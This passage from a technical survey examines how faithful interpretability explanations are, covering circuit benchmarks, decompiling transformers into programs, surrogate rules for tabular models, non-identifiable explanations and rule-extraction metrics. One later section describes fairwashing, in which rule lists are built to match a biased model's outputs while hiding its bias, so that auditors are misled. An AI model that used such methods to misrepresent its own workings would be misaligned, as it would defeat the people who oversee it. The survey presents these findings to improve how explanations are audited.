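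The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained network. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the effect of removing components on accuracy was also more like that in ordinary networks than it was for compiled networks. The benchmark can distinguish between methods that earlier tests could not. ACDC was clearly better at finding circuits than a version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004).

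The known answer is less certain for InterpBench's more realistic networks. A compiled network follows its program by construction, but the evidence for an InterpBench network is that it passed interchange interventions. The benchmark therefore can't expose a weakness in interchange interventions. The components that the program doesn't use are inactive only on the task's own inputs. Each network also performs a single task, so it has too few features to show the overlapping storage found in larger models.

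### Turning trained transformers into programs

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that were not trained to follow a particular program. Its method rewrites the whole network as a program, then cuts the program down.

Transformers repeatedly apply layer normalization, which divides the values at each position by a measure of their spread. This measure varies with the input, but the method must replace it with a constant to rewrite the network as a program. Huang and colleagues prove that if this replacement does not change the outputs, a program in their dialect, D-RASP, computes exactly the same function as the network. In practice, they fit the constants and accept a small change in the outputs.

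The exact program is usually far too long to read. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol in a string, the program for a one-layer network had 56 lines and the program for a four-layer network had 16,201,616. The second step replaces connections with fixed values while keeping the outputs close to the network's. This reduced both programs to the same three lines, which compute each symbol's share of the string so far and output the symbol with the largest share.

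Another program copies a string in which no symbol repeats. At each position, it stores the preceding symbol. To choose the next output, it finds the position whose stored symbol matches the current one and copies the symbol at that position. Researchers had already proposed this mechanism for the task, and here it was extracted automatically from the weights.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted a network as generalizing if it was at least 90% accurate on the longest strings. Of 11 algorithmic tasks, eight had at least one network that generalized, and the method produced a program for each. It failed on the other three, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

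For those eight tasks, they also trained ten networks each from different random starting points:

| Task | Networks that generalized | Networks decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting upwards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
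| Copying, no repeated pair of symbols | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In the first row, ten networks gave seven different circuits but a single program. The networks apparently learned the same algorithm but implemented it in different components.

Whether a network generalizes is strongly but not perfectly linked to whether it can be decompiled. At least three of these 80 networks yielded a program even though they did not generalize, and at least three others generalized but yielded no program. Exceptions are more common among formal languages. Networks generalized on 14 of 17 languages, but the method succeeded on only nine of those 14. It failed on the fourth Tomita grammar, "no three 0s in a row", although that network was perfect at every length tested. It worked on brackets nested up to two, four and twelve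 deep, but not on brackets nested up to three deep.

Part of the link between a network's accuracy on long strings and whether it can be decompiled could come from the test itself. A program has to match the network on strings of up to 150 symbols, and a network that fails on long strings may behave erratically there. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on short strings and poor on long ones. When they compared the programs and networks only on short strings, three of the six became decompilable. The other three did not, so erratic behaviour on long strings explains only some of the failures.

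### What a 90% match permits

A program passes if it gives the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every position that the network was trained to predict. For an output of 100 symbols, the program would need to agree with the network on about 99.9% of individual symbols if disagreements were independent. When the answer is a single symbol, as in the majority task, the program needs to agree on only 90% of symbols.

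A program could also pass the threshold despite failing systematically. If input lengths are spread evenly up to 150, it could be wrong on every string longer than 135 symbols, which would undermine its use as an explanation of why the network handles long strings. The programs that passed had an average match of 95%, which leaves less room for such a failure. Reporting the match separately for each range of lengths would show whether this happens.

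The evidence about internal steps is better than for a surrogate, because every line of the unpruned program corresponds to something in the network. But pruning adjusts the program's fixed values to reproduce the network's outputs, and the match score also compares outputs. Interchange interventions on the remaining variables would test the steps directly. For example, swapping the copying program's "preceding symbol" between two strings should change the network's next output exactly as it changes the program's.

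People also have to interpret parts of the programs. The method replaced only 34% of the selection steps and 19% of the per-position functions with named operations, such as "the symbols are equal". The rest are tables of numbers or functions, and a person inspecting them may find a pattern more convincing than the evidence warrants.

### A four-part test for models of tables

Larger networks rarely reduce to a three-line program, so some researchers explain only the last stage of the computation. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied three transformers that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four conditions:

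1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its labels agree with the model's with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out data.
4. It survives an intervention that keeps only the components named in the rule.

For a model called TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote in which each labelled row counts as a vote for its own label, weighted by the attention it receives in one late layer. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest. The first rule met all four conditions on 40 of 49 datasets and the second on 43. A vote was also the best rule for the third model, Mitra, but the vote's accuracy was 4.5 points below Mitra's, so it failed the second condition.

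Biloš and colleagues then tried each type of rule on all three models. These are the mean accuracies over the 49 datasets:

| Model | The model itself | Attention vote | Nearest class average | Five nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% | 54.7% | 61.7% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% | 78.9% | 77.6% |

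The vote and the class average clearly fit different models, which is good evidence that TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 work differently. An intervention also supports the vote as a description of TabPFNv2. Making the attention in its late layer uniform reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%, about the same as always predicting the most common label. This shows that the model depends on that attention pattern, though later layers may also contribute when there are many classes.

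The first row fits poorly with the claim that the vote is faithful. The vote's accuracy averages five points below TabPFNv2's, a larger gap than the one that ruled it out for Mitra. If the gap is at most three points on 40 datasets, it must average at least 14 points on the other nine. This is possible, since the vote tracks the model less well as the number of classes grows, but an average pass rate would hide such large gaps.

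The second row raises a different problem, because three rules come within about a point of TabICLv2's accuracy. Biloš and colleagues prefer the class average because it has no parameters to fit and shows how the model arranges the classes. Those reasons make the rule useful but don't show that the model computes averages. They acknowledge that their rules "are not claims about internal computation", and value them partly for predicting failures. For instance, if TabPFNv2 behaves like a weighted vote, flipping the labels of the rows that receive the most attention should damage its predictions, and it does.

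### When several explanations pass

An explanation is *identifiable* under a given test if it is the only one that passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether explanations are identifiable under common tests of internal computation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

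The researchers first took candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold each intermediate value. They tried two of 56 possible algorithms. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, so the test did not distinguish between them. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings, excluding mappings contained in larger ones. Each mapping pairs an algorithm with locations in the network, so 159 mappings does not mean that the network follows 159 different algorithms.

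They also worked in the other direction, first removing parts of the network to find all 85 circuits that still computed XOR. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activity of each circuit's units, and found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit.

More than one logical rule can describe the same unit. If a unit outputs x1 + x2 for binary inputs, its possible values are 0, 1 and 2. The unit computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on". Both descriptions fit every input, and each additional unit multiplies the number of possible descriptions.

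As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates.

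These are toy networks, and nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large one. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. It is an open question whether language models, which share their units among many more tasks, have fewer working circuits.

### When the mapping does the work

In the examples so far, each intermediate value is stored in particular units. Real networks often spread one value over many units, so researchers generalize the swap. They apply a reversible function, the *alignment map*, to the whole hidden layer, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then apply the function's inverse. They usually train the map to maximize interchange intervention accuracy.

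Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on the map, a network can align perfectly with any algorithm for its task. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings and digital images do.
- Every input produces a different state in every hidden layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
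- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the key one because, if every input produces a distinct state, the state identifies the input, and an unrestricted map can compute any variable of any algorithm from that state. After the swap, the map only has to put the network in a state that gives the desired output.

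The two-switch network violates this assumption. Its hidden units are in the same state whether only the first switch is on or only the second. In program B, "first" is true in the first case and false in the second, so no map on those units could make program B fit. In a network whose units can take any value, small differences between inputs usually remain in the units' values, and the map can use them to tell the inputs apart.

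The experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one, Pythia language models had to complete the sentence about John and Mary. The candidate algorithm checks which of the two names comes first in the second part of the sentence. With a flexible map, models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on this algorithm, although they couldn't do the task. Only the fully trained model came close to 100% with a linear map, which only rotates or reflects the hidden values.

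In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the results of comparing the vectors within each pair seemed to fade in the third layer. With flexible maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so a conclusion about where the network stores something can depend entirely on the choice of map. Even a randomly initialized network scored over 80% with flexible maps.

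The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it. For one algorithm, which first copies one of the vectors, the flexible map never scored much above 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. An untrained network is also a useful control. If it scores 95% and the trained one scores 97%, nearly all of the score comes from the map.

### Possible responses and their costs

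The most direct response is to restrict the map, for example to linear functions or to whole units, so that it can't solve the task by itself. But the evaluator may miss values that the network stores non-linearly, and there is good evidence that some networks do this. A low score can then result from either a wrong program or a map too simple to find the program's variables. Restricting the map also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues assigned values directly to groups of units, with no trained map, and still found 159 perfect mappings.

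An explanation is less likely to pass several tests by accident than one. An evaluator could require matching outputs, correct results under interchange interventions, and no effect from components left out of the explanation, as InterpBench does during training. Requiring all three would reject some explanations that are mostly right. Each test needs a threshold, and Mitra's voting rule fell short on accuracy by only 1.5 points. The tests can also share a weakness, such as using the same inputs.

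Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Huang and colleagues do this by selecting the shortest program with a 90% match. This produces readable explanations, but the network may use a longer method. Program length also depends on the language, since averaging over all earlier symbols takes one line in D-RASP but would take many in a language of logic gates. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for an entirely different one because it has one extra node.

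Finally, an evaluator can accept several explanations if they predict the network equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but lead to the same predictions. They also recount a dispute in which critics argued that interchange interventions can activate dormant pathways. Part of the reply was that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network. For those purposes, several explanations may be as good as one. But this view leaves open which steps the network normally takes. That matters when someone wants to remove a computation, because deleting it from one place may leave a second copy working elsewhere.

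*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) avoids the problem by testing only whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying that algorithm. The method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as often as it resembles the first. The score runs from 0, when the two groups of variants are always distinguishable, to 1, when they never are.

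The measure was tested on six hand-written RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. The InterpBench training method produced 100 networks from each program. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not have separated them by program. Pairs of networks made from the same program scored high. Pairs made from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

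A high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm. The method also compares internal states through linear functions, so it depends on the same restriction as the first response. On the task with John and Mary, its results mostly agreed with earlier studies, in which GPT-2 and Pythia models used different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation for this.

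## Comparing extraction methods and reporting the results

The tests described so far each score one explanation of one network. Choosing between extraction methods requires comparing these scores, but a higher score may reflect an easier test, a longer rule set or a lucky run rather than a better method.

### Equal conditions

A fair comparison gives every method the same trained networks, test inputs and number of queries to each network. When Lal and Mithal compared NN2Rules with TREPAN, they used a simplified TREPAN that learned only from the training examples. The original also queries the network for labels on new inputs, so the comparison left out the main difference between TREPAN and an ordinary tree algorithm. The results tell us about surrogate trees fitted to training data, but not about TREPAN itself. NN2Rules also uses the network's weights, an advantage that equal query budgets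 don't remove, so a comparison should state what information each method can use.

If researchers try 50 settings for their own method and one for a rival, part of the difference in scores comes from the extra tuning. They can avoid this by tuning each method with the same number of settings or the same computing time.

### Fidelity against size

Adding rules usually raises fidelity, so the choice of size can decide which method wins. Take the network that computes the MONK-1 rule, where a robot is positive if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Two methods explain it, with "negative" as the default:

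- A greedy tree adds one test at a time and stops when no single test improves its predictions. It finds the red jacket and then stops, because among the other robots neither head shape nor body shape gives any clue by itself.
- A fixed-order list is exact, but each rule must name the features in order, starting with the head and body and reaching the jacket fifth. NN2Rules has a similar restriction. Three rules cover the matching shapes, and the list needs another 36 to cover red jackets on robots whose shapes differ.

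| Positive rules allowed | Greedy tree | Fixed-order list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 75% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 75% | 86.6% |
| 39 | 75% | 100% |

The tree has higher fidelity with a limit of one or two rules, and the list has higher fidelity with a limit of three or more. A paper that reported only one size could therefore find either method better. A plot of fidelity against size would show this reversal and how far both methods fall short of the best answer, a four-rule list with 100% fidelity.

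Counting rules also understates how much a person has to read, since the last 36 rules in the fixed-order list have five conditions each. Lal and Mithal did plot fidelity against size, but they measured size as a percentage of each dataset's full list. At 20%, a person would have to read about 2,560 rules for the income data and 36 for the cars data. The income curve rises fastest on their plot, although its rule list is by far the hardest to read.

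### Repeating the training and the extraction

Retraining a network from a different random start can change what it learns, and rerunning the same extraction program can change the rules. Lal and Mithal report one network per dataset, so their results don't measure either kind of variation.

Suppose an evaluator trains ten networks and runs the extraction five times on each. The 50 rule sets form 100 pairs from the same network and 1,125 pairs from different networks. For each pair, the evaluator measures how often the two rule sets give different outputs, since equivalent rule sets can be written differently.

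Rule sets from different networks may disagree because the networks differ or because the extraction method is unstable. Measuring how often the networks disagree, and how often repeated extractions from one network disagree, helps distinguish these causes. Suppose the rule sets disagree on 9% of inputs. If the networks disagree on 8% and repeated extractions on only 1%, the rules differ mostly because the networks do, as faithful rules should. If the networks disagree on only 2% and repeated extractions on 8%, the extraction method is unstable.

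High fidelity limits this instability, because two rule sets that each match the same network on 95% of inputs can disagree on at most 10% of them. But this limit holds only for the inputs tested, so an evaluator should also compare the rule sets on inputs where correlated features, such as the fever and the cough, appear separately.

The same design shows how precisely the evaluator knows a method's average fidelity. With T networks and E extractions from each,

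variance of the average = σ²(training) / T + σ²(extraction) / (T × E)

Suppose fidelity has a standard deviation of three percentage points between networks and two between extractions from the same network. Fifty extractions from a single network leave an uncertainty of about three points in mean fidelity, because repeating the extraction doesn't average out the variation between networks. Five extractions from each of ten networks reduce the uncertainty to about one point. When two methods explain the same networks, the evaluator should calculate the difference in fidelity for each network and average those differences. This cancels out variation that affects both methods equally, such as some networks being harder to explain.

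### How choosing the best run inflates a score

Suppose ten rule sets all have a true fidelity of 90%, and an evaluator tests each on a separate random sample of 300 inputs. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 92.6%, and the highest of 100 would be about 94%. Reporting the highest score therefore overstates the method's fidelity on new inputs by two to four points. If the evaluator tests all the rule sets on the same 300 inputs, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the overstatement is usually smaller.

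Tuning on the test data has the same effect, whether the researcher is choosing a size limit, a default class or which rules to delete. Researchers can avoid this by making every choice on separate validation inputs and using the test inputs once, at the end. Choosing the best of ten runs is legitimate if the choice is part of the method and the chosen run is then tested on fresh data. It is unfair to compare one method's best run with another's average.

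### Testing the metrics themselves

A fidelity score can also mislead because the metric is faulty. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four metrics for feature attributions, which give each input feature an importance score. These metrics measure whether changing parts of the input changes the model's output in line with the importance scores.

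The researchers trained decision trees on pictures of circles, squares and crosses, then built an explanation of each prediction from the tree itself. Every pixel tested on the path to the leaf counted as important, with a weight based on impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at that point. The researchers considered these explanations perfect, so a good metric should have given them perfect scores.

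| Metric | Score expected | Plain background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86.3 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to altered images that look unlike anything in the training data, although one of the metrics, Region Perturbation, didn't get worse on those backgrounds.

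The test is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers took the path directly from the tree but had to construct the weights themselves. For example, a tree might test x1, then x2, and output 1 only if both are on. When both are on, switching off either one lowers the output by 1, yet the usual impurity measures give x2 more weight. No other weights would satisfy Infidelity either, because it requires the weights of the changed features to add up to the change in output. Each weight would have to be 1, but switching off both features also lowers the output by only 1, so the two weights would have to add up to 1 as well, which is impossible. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect the limits of importance scores instead of faults in the metrics.

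Fidelity for rules passes the basic test of giving a perfect explanation a perfect score. If an evaluator uses a copy of a decision tree to explain that tree, the two agree on every input and fidelity is 100%. More elaborate scores can fail this test, as exact rule matching does when it penalizes a rule set that is equivalent to the correct one but written differently. Before relying on a score, an evaluator can apply it to rules known to be correct, then to the same rules with one deliberate error, and check that the correct rules get a perfect score and the altered rules a lower one. The warning about altered inputs also applies to rules, since a low score on strange inputs may not predict performance on ordinary ones.

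### Why criteria disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) also attributes conflicts between metrics to differences in the claims they test. Suppose a network answers "positive" when x1 and x2 are both on, or when x3 and x4 are both on. Suppose also that all four are on, and two explanations each name two features as the reason for the answer.

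| Features named | Keep only these features | Remove only these features |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | Still positive | Still positive |
| x1 and x3 | Becomes negative | Becomes negative |

*Sufficiency* measures whether the named features are enough to preserve the answer, and the pair x1 and x2 scores higher on it. *Comprehensiveness* measures whether removing the named features changes the answer, and the pair x1 and x3 scores higher on it. The rankings differ because the two criteria measure different properties, not because of a measurement error.

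Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and found that they differ in three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one score. The researchers argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide these choices, because the instruction to "be faithful" does not specify them.

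Their main example is the notice in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits the joint effect equally, so each of the first two factors gets 2, and a notice with two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

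The analysis covers only importance scores and selected features, but evaluating rules involves the same choices. The evaluator chooses the inputs, decides whether to compare labels or scores, and either averages the results or requires agreement on every input. For example, a rule that matches the network on 999 of the 1,000 inputs it covers has 99.9% average agreement but isn't sound, because soundness requires it to match on all of them.

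A list of two features can be read in several ways, so rules leave less room for disagreement about what an explanation means. For the network above, the rule "IF x1 AND x2 THEN positive" is true, and "IF x1 AND x3 THEN positive" is false.

### High fidelity with an important feature missing

Rules can match a network on nearly every input and still fail to reproduce an important feature of its behavior. Suppose a network approves 450 of 900 loan applicants from a majority group and 30 of 100 from a minority. A rule set approves 20 more of the minority applicants and otherwise agrees with the network. Its fidelity is 98%, but it approves half of each group, so it doesn't show the network's difference in approval rates.

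In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that a company could produce such explanations deliberately. Their program searches for short rule lists that match a model's outputs but treat two groups more equally. In one experiment, a model predicted high incomes for men more often than for women. The gap was 13 percentage points among the people whose predictions the rule list had to explain. The researchers generated up to 600 rule lists, kept those that at least halved the gap, and chose the one with the highest fidelity. It matched the model on 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 5.8 points. A separate tool ranked gender as the second most influential feature in the model and the least influential in the rule list.

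Part of the smaller gap could come from predicting fewer high incomes for everybody, since a list that always predicts "low income" has no gap. The same procedure was much less convincing on data about reoffending, where fidelity was only 74.8%. But the researchers found suitable lists for several types of model, including a neural network. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports the same kind of trade-off between fidelity and unfairness for rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression.

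In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether people notice the omission. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates. They showed 41 law students either the classifier or one of three explanations, and asked whether the students would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
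|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | Included | Omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Omitted | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but the contrast is large. The fidelity scores of the three explanations differ by less than two points, so a reader could not have predicted the contrast from them.

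High fidelity on a dataset doesn't establish which features a network uses. Rules can replace a feature the network uses with others that predict it, or omit it with little loss of fidelity if it affects few decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity, using two features that always have the same value, like the fever and the cough.

Several checks can expose the problem:

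- Change only the omitted feature and run the network again. A single changed output proves that the network uses that feature, though the altered input may be unrealistic.
- Compare the network's approval rates with those of the rules for each group. This is necessary even if the first check finds nothing, because a network can use postcodes as a substitute for race.
- Measure fidelity on new people. Aïvodji and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group used to fit the rules.
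- Let readers request other explanations, such as separate rules for each race. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried this with six more participants, and only one trusted the model.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest explanations based on cause and effect instead of correlation.

### A reporting checklist, applied to one claim

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, claim an "exact translation" of a trained network into logical rules. They fitted a decision tree to the network's outputs, converted the tree into rules and deleted the rules that seemed unnecessary. The table applies a reporting checklist to their breast cancer experiment.

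| What to report | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| The claim: outputs, source of the data or internal steps | "Exact translation", though it later calls the tree an approximation |
| The network's accuracy and the number of training runs | 94% accuracy, number of runs not given |
| The test inputs and any earlier use of them | Held-out cases, with no separate validation set described |
| The rules' size, default answer and convention for clashes | 14 rules, cut to 11 or 4, with no default or convention stated |
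| Fidelity, overall and by class, with its uncertainty | A definition but no value |
| The label-trained baseline and fidelity on the network's errors | Neither |
| Access to the network, queries, settings tried and how the final rules were chosen | 469 rule-removal experiments and two other selection methods |
| Variation over training and extraction runs | Not given |
| Tests for features that the rules omit | None |

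The accuracies alone show that the rules did not match the network exactly. The network was right on 94% of test cases and the full set of 14 rules on 89%, so they must have disagreed on at least 5%. The final four rules were 92% accurate, which puts their fidelity between 86% and 98%. In a second experiment, on diabetes, the network was 77% accurate and the final eight rules 73%, so their fidelity could be anywhere from 50% to 96%.

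The step from tree to rules, which Alsowail and colleagues describe as exact, may also contain an error. Two of the 14 rules have only one condition, and those conditions test different measurements. Every path in a decision tree starts with the same test, so these rules can't both be complete paths. They may be shortened rules that are correct only when read in order, but the rebuilt network combines all the rules for a class with OR, which ignores their order. Shortening would also explain why the paper describes some rules as conflicting, since the paths of a tree never overlap.

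The choice of which rules to remove raises a further doubt, because the researchers seem to have made it using the same cases that they used for the final score. Removing the three "harmful" rules improved accuracy from 89% to 92%, or by about six cases if the test set had 171, which is consistent with the published accuracies. With 14 rules, there are 469 ways to remove one, two or three, so some of this gain may be luck. The researchers also chose the combination for its accuracy. If the deleted rules had reproduced the network's mistakes, removing them would have lowered fidelity.

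The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that four readable rules classified about 92% of these breast cancer cases correctly. That may interest someone who wants a simple classifier, though the score needs confirmation on new cases. But a hospital that runs the original network can't tell from the paper which patients the rules and the network would classify differently, or whether the rules reproduce any of the network's errors.
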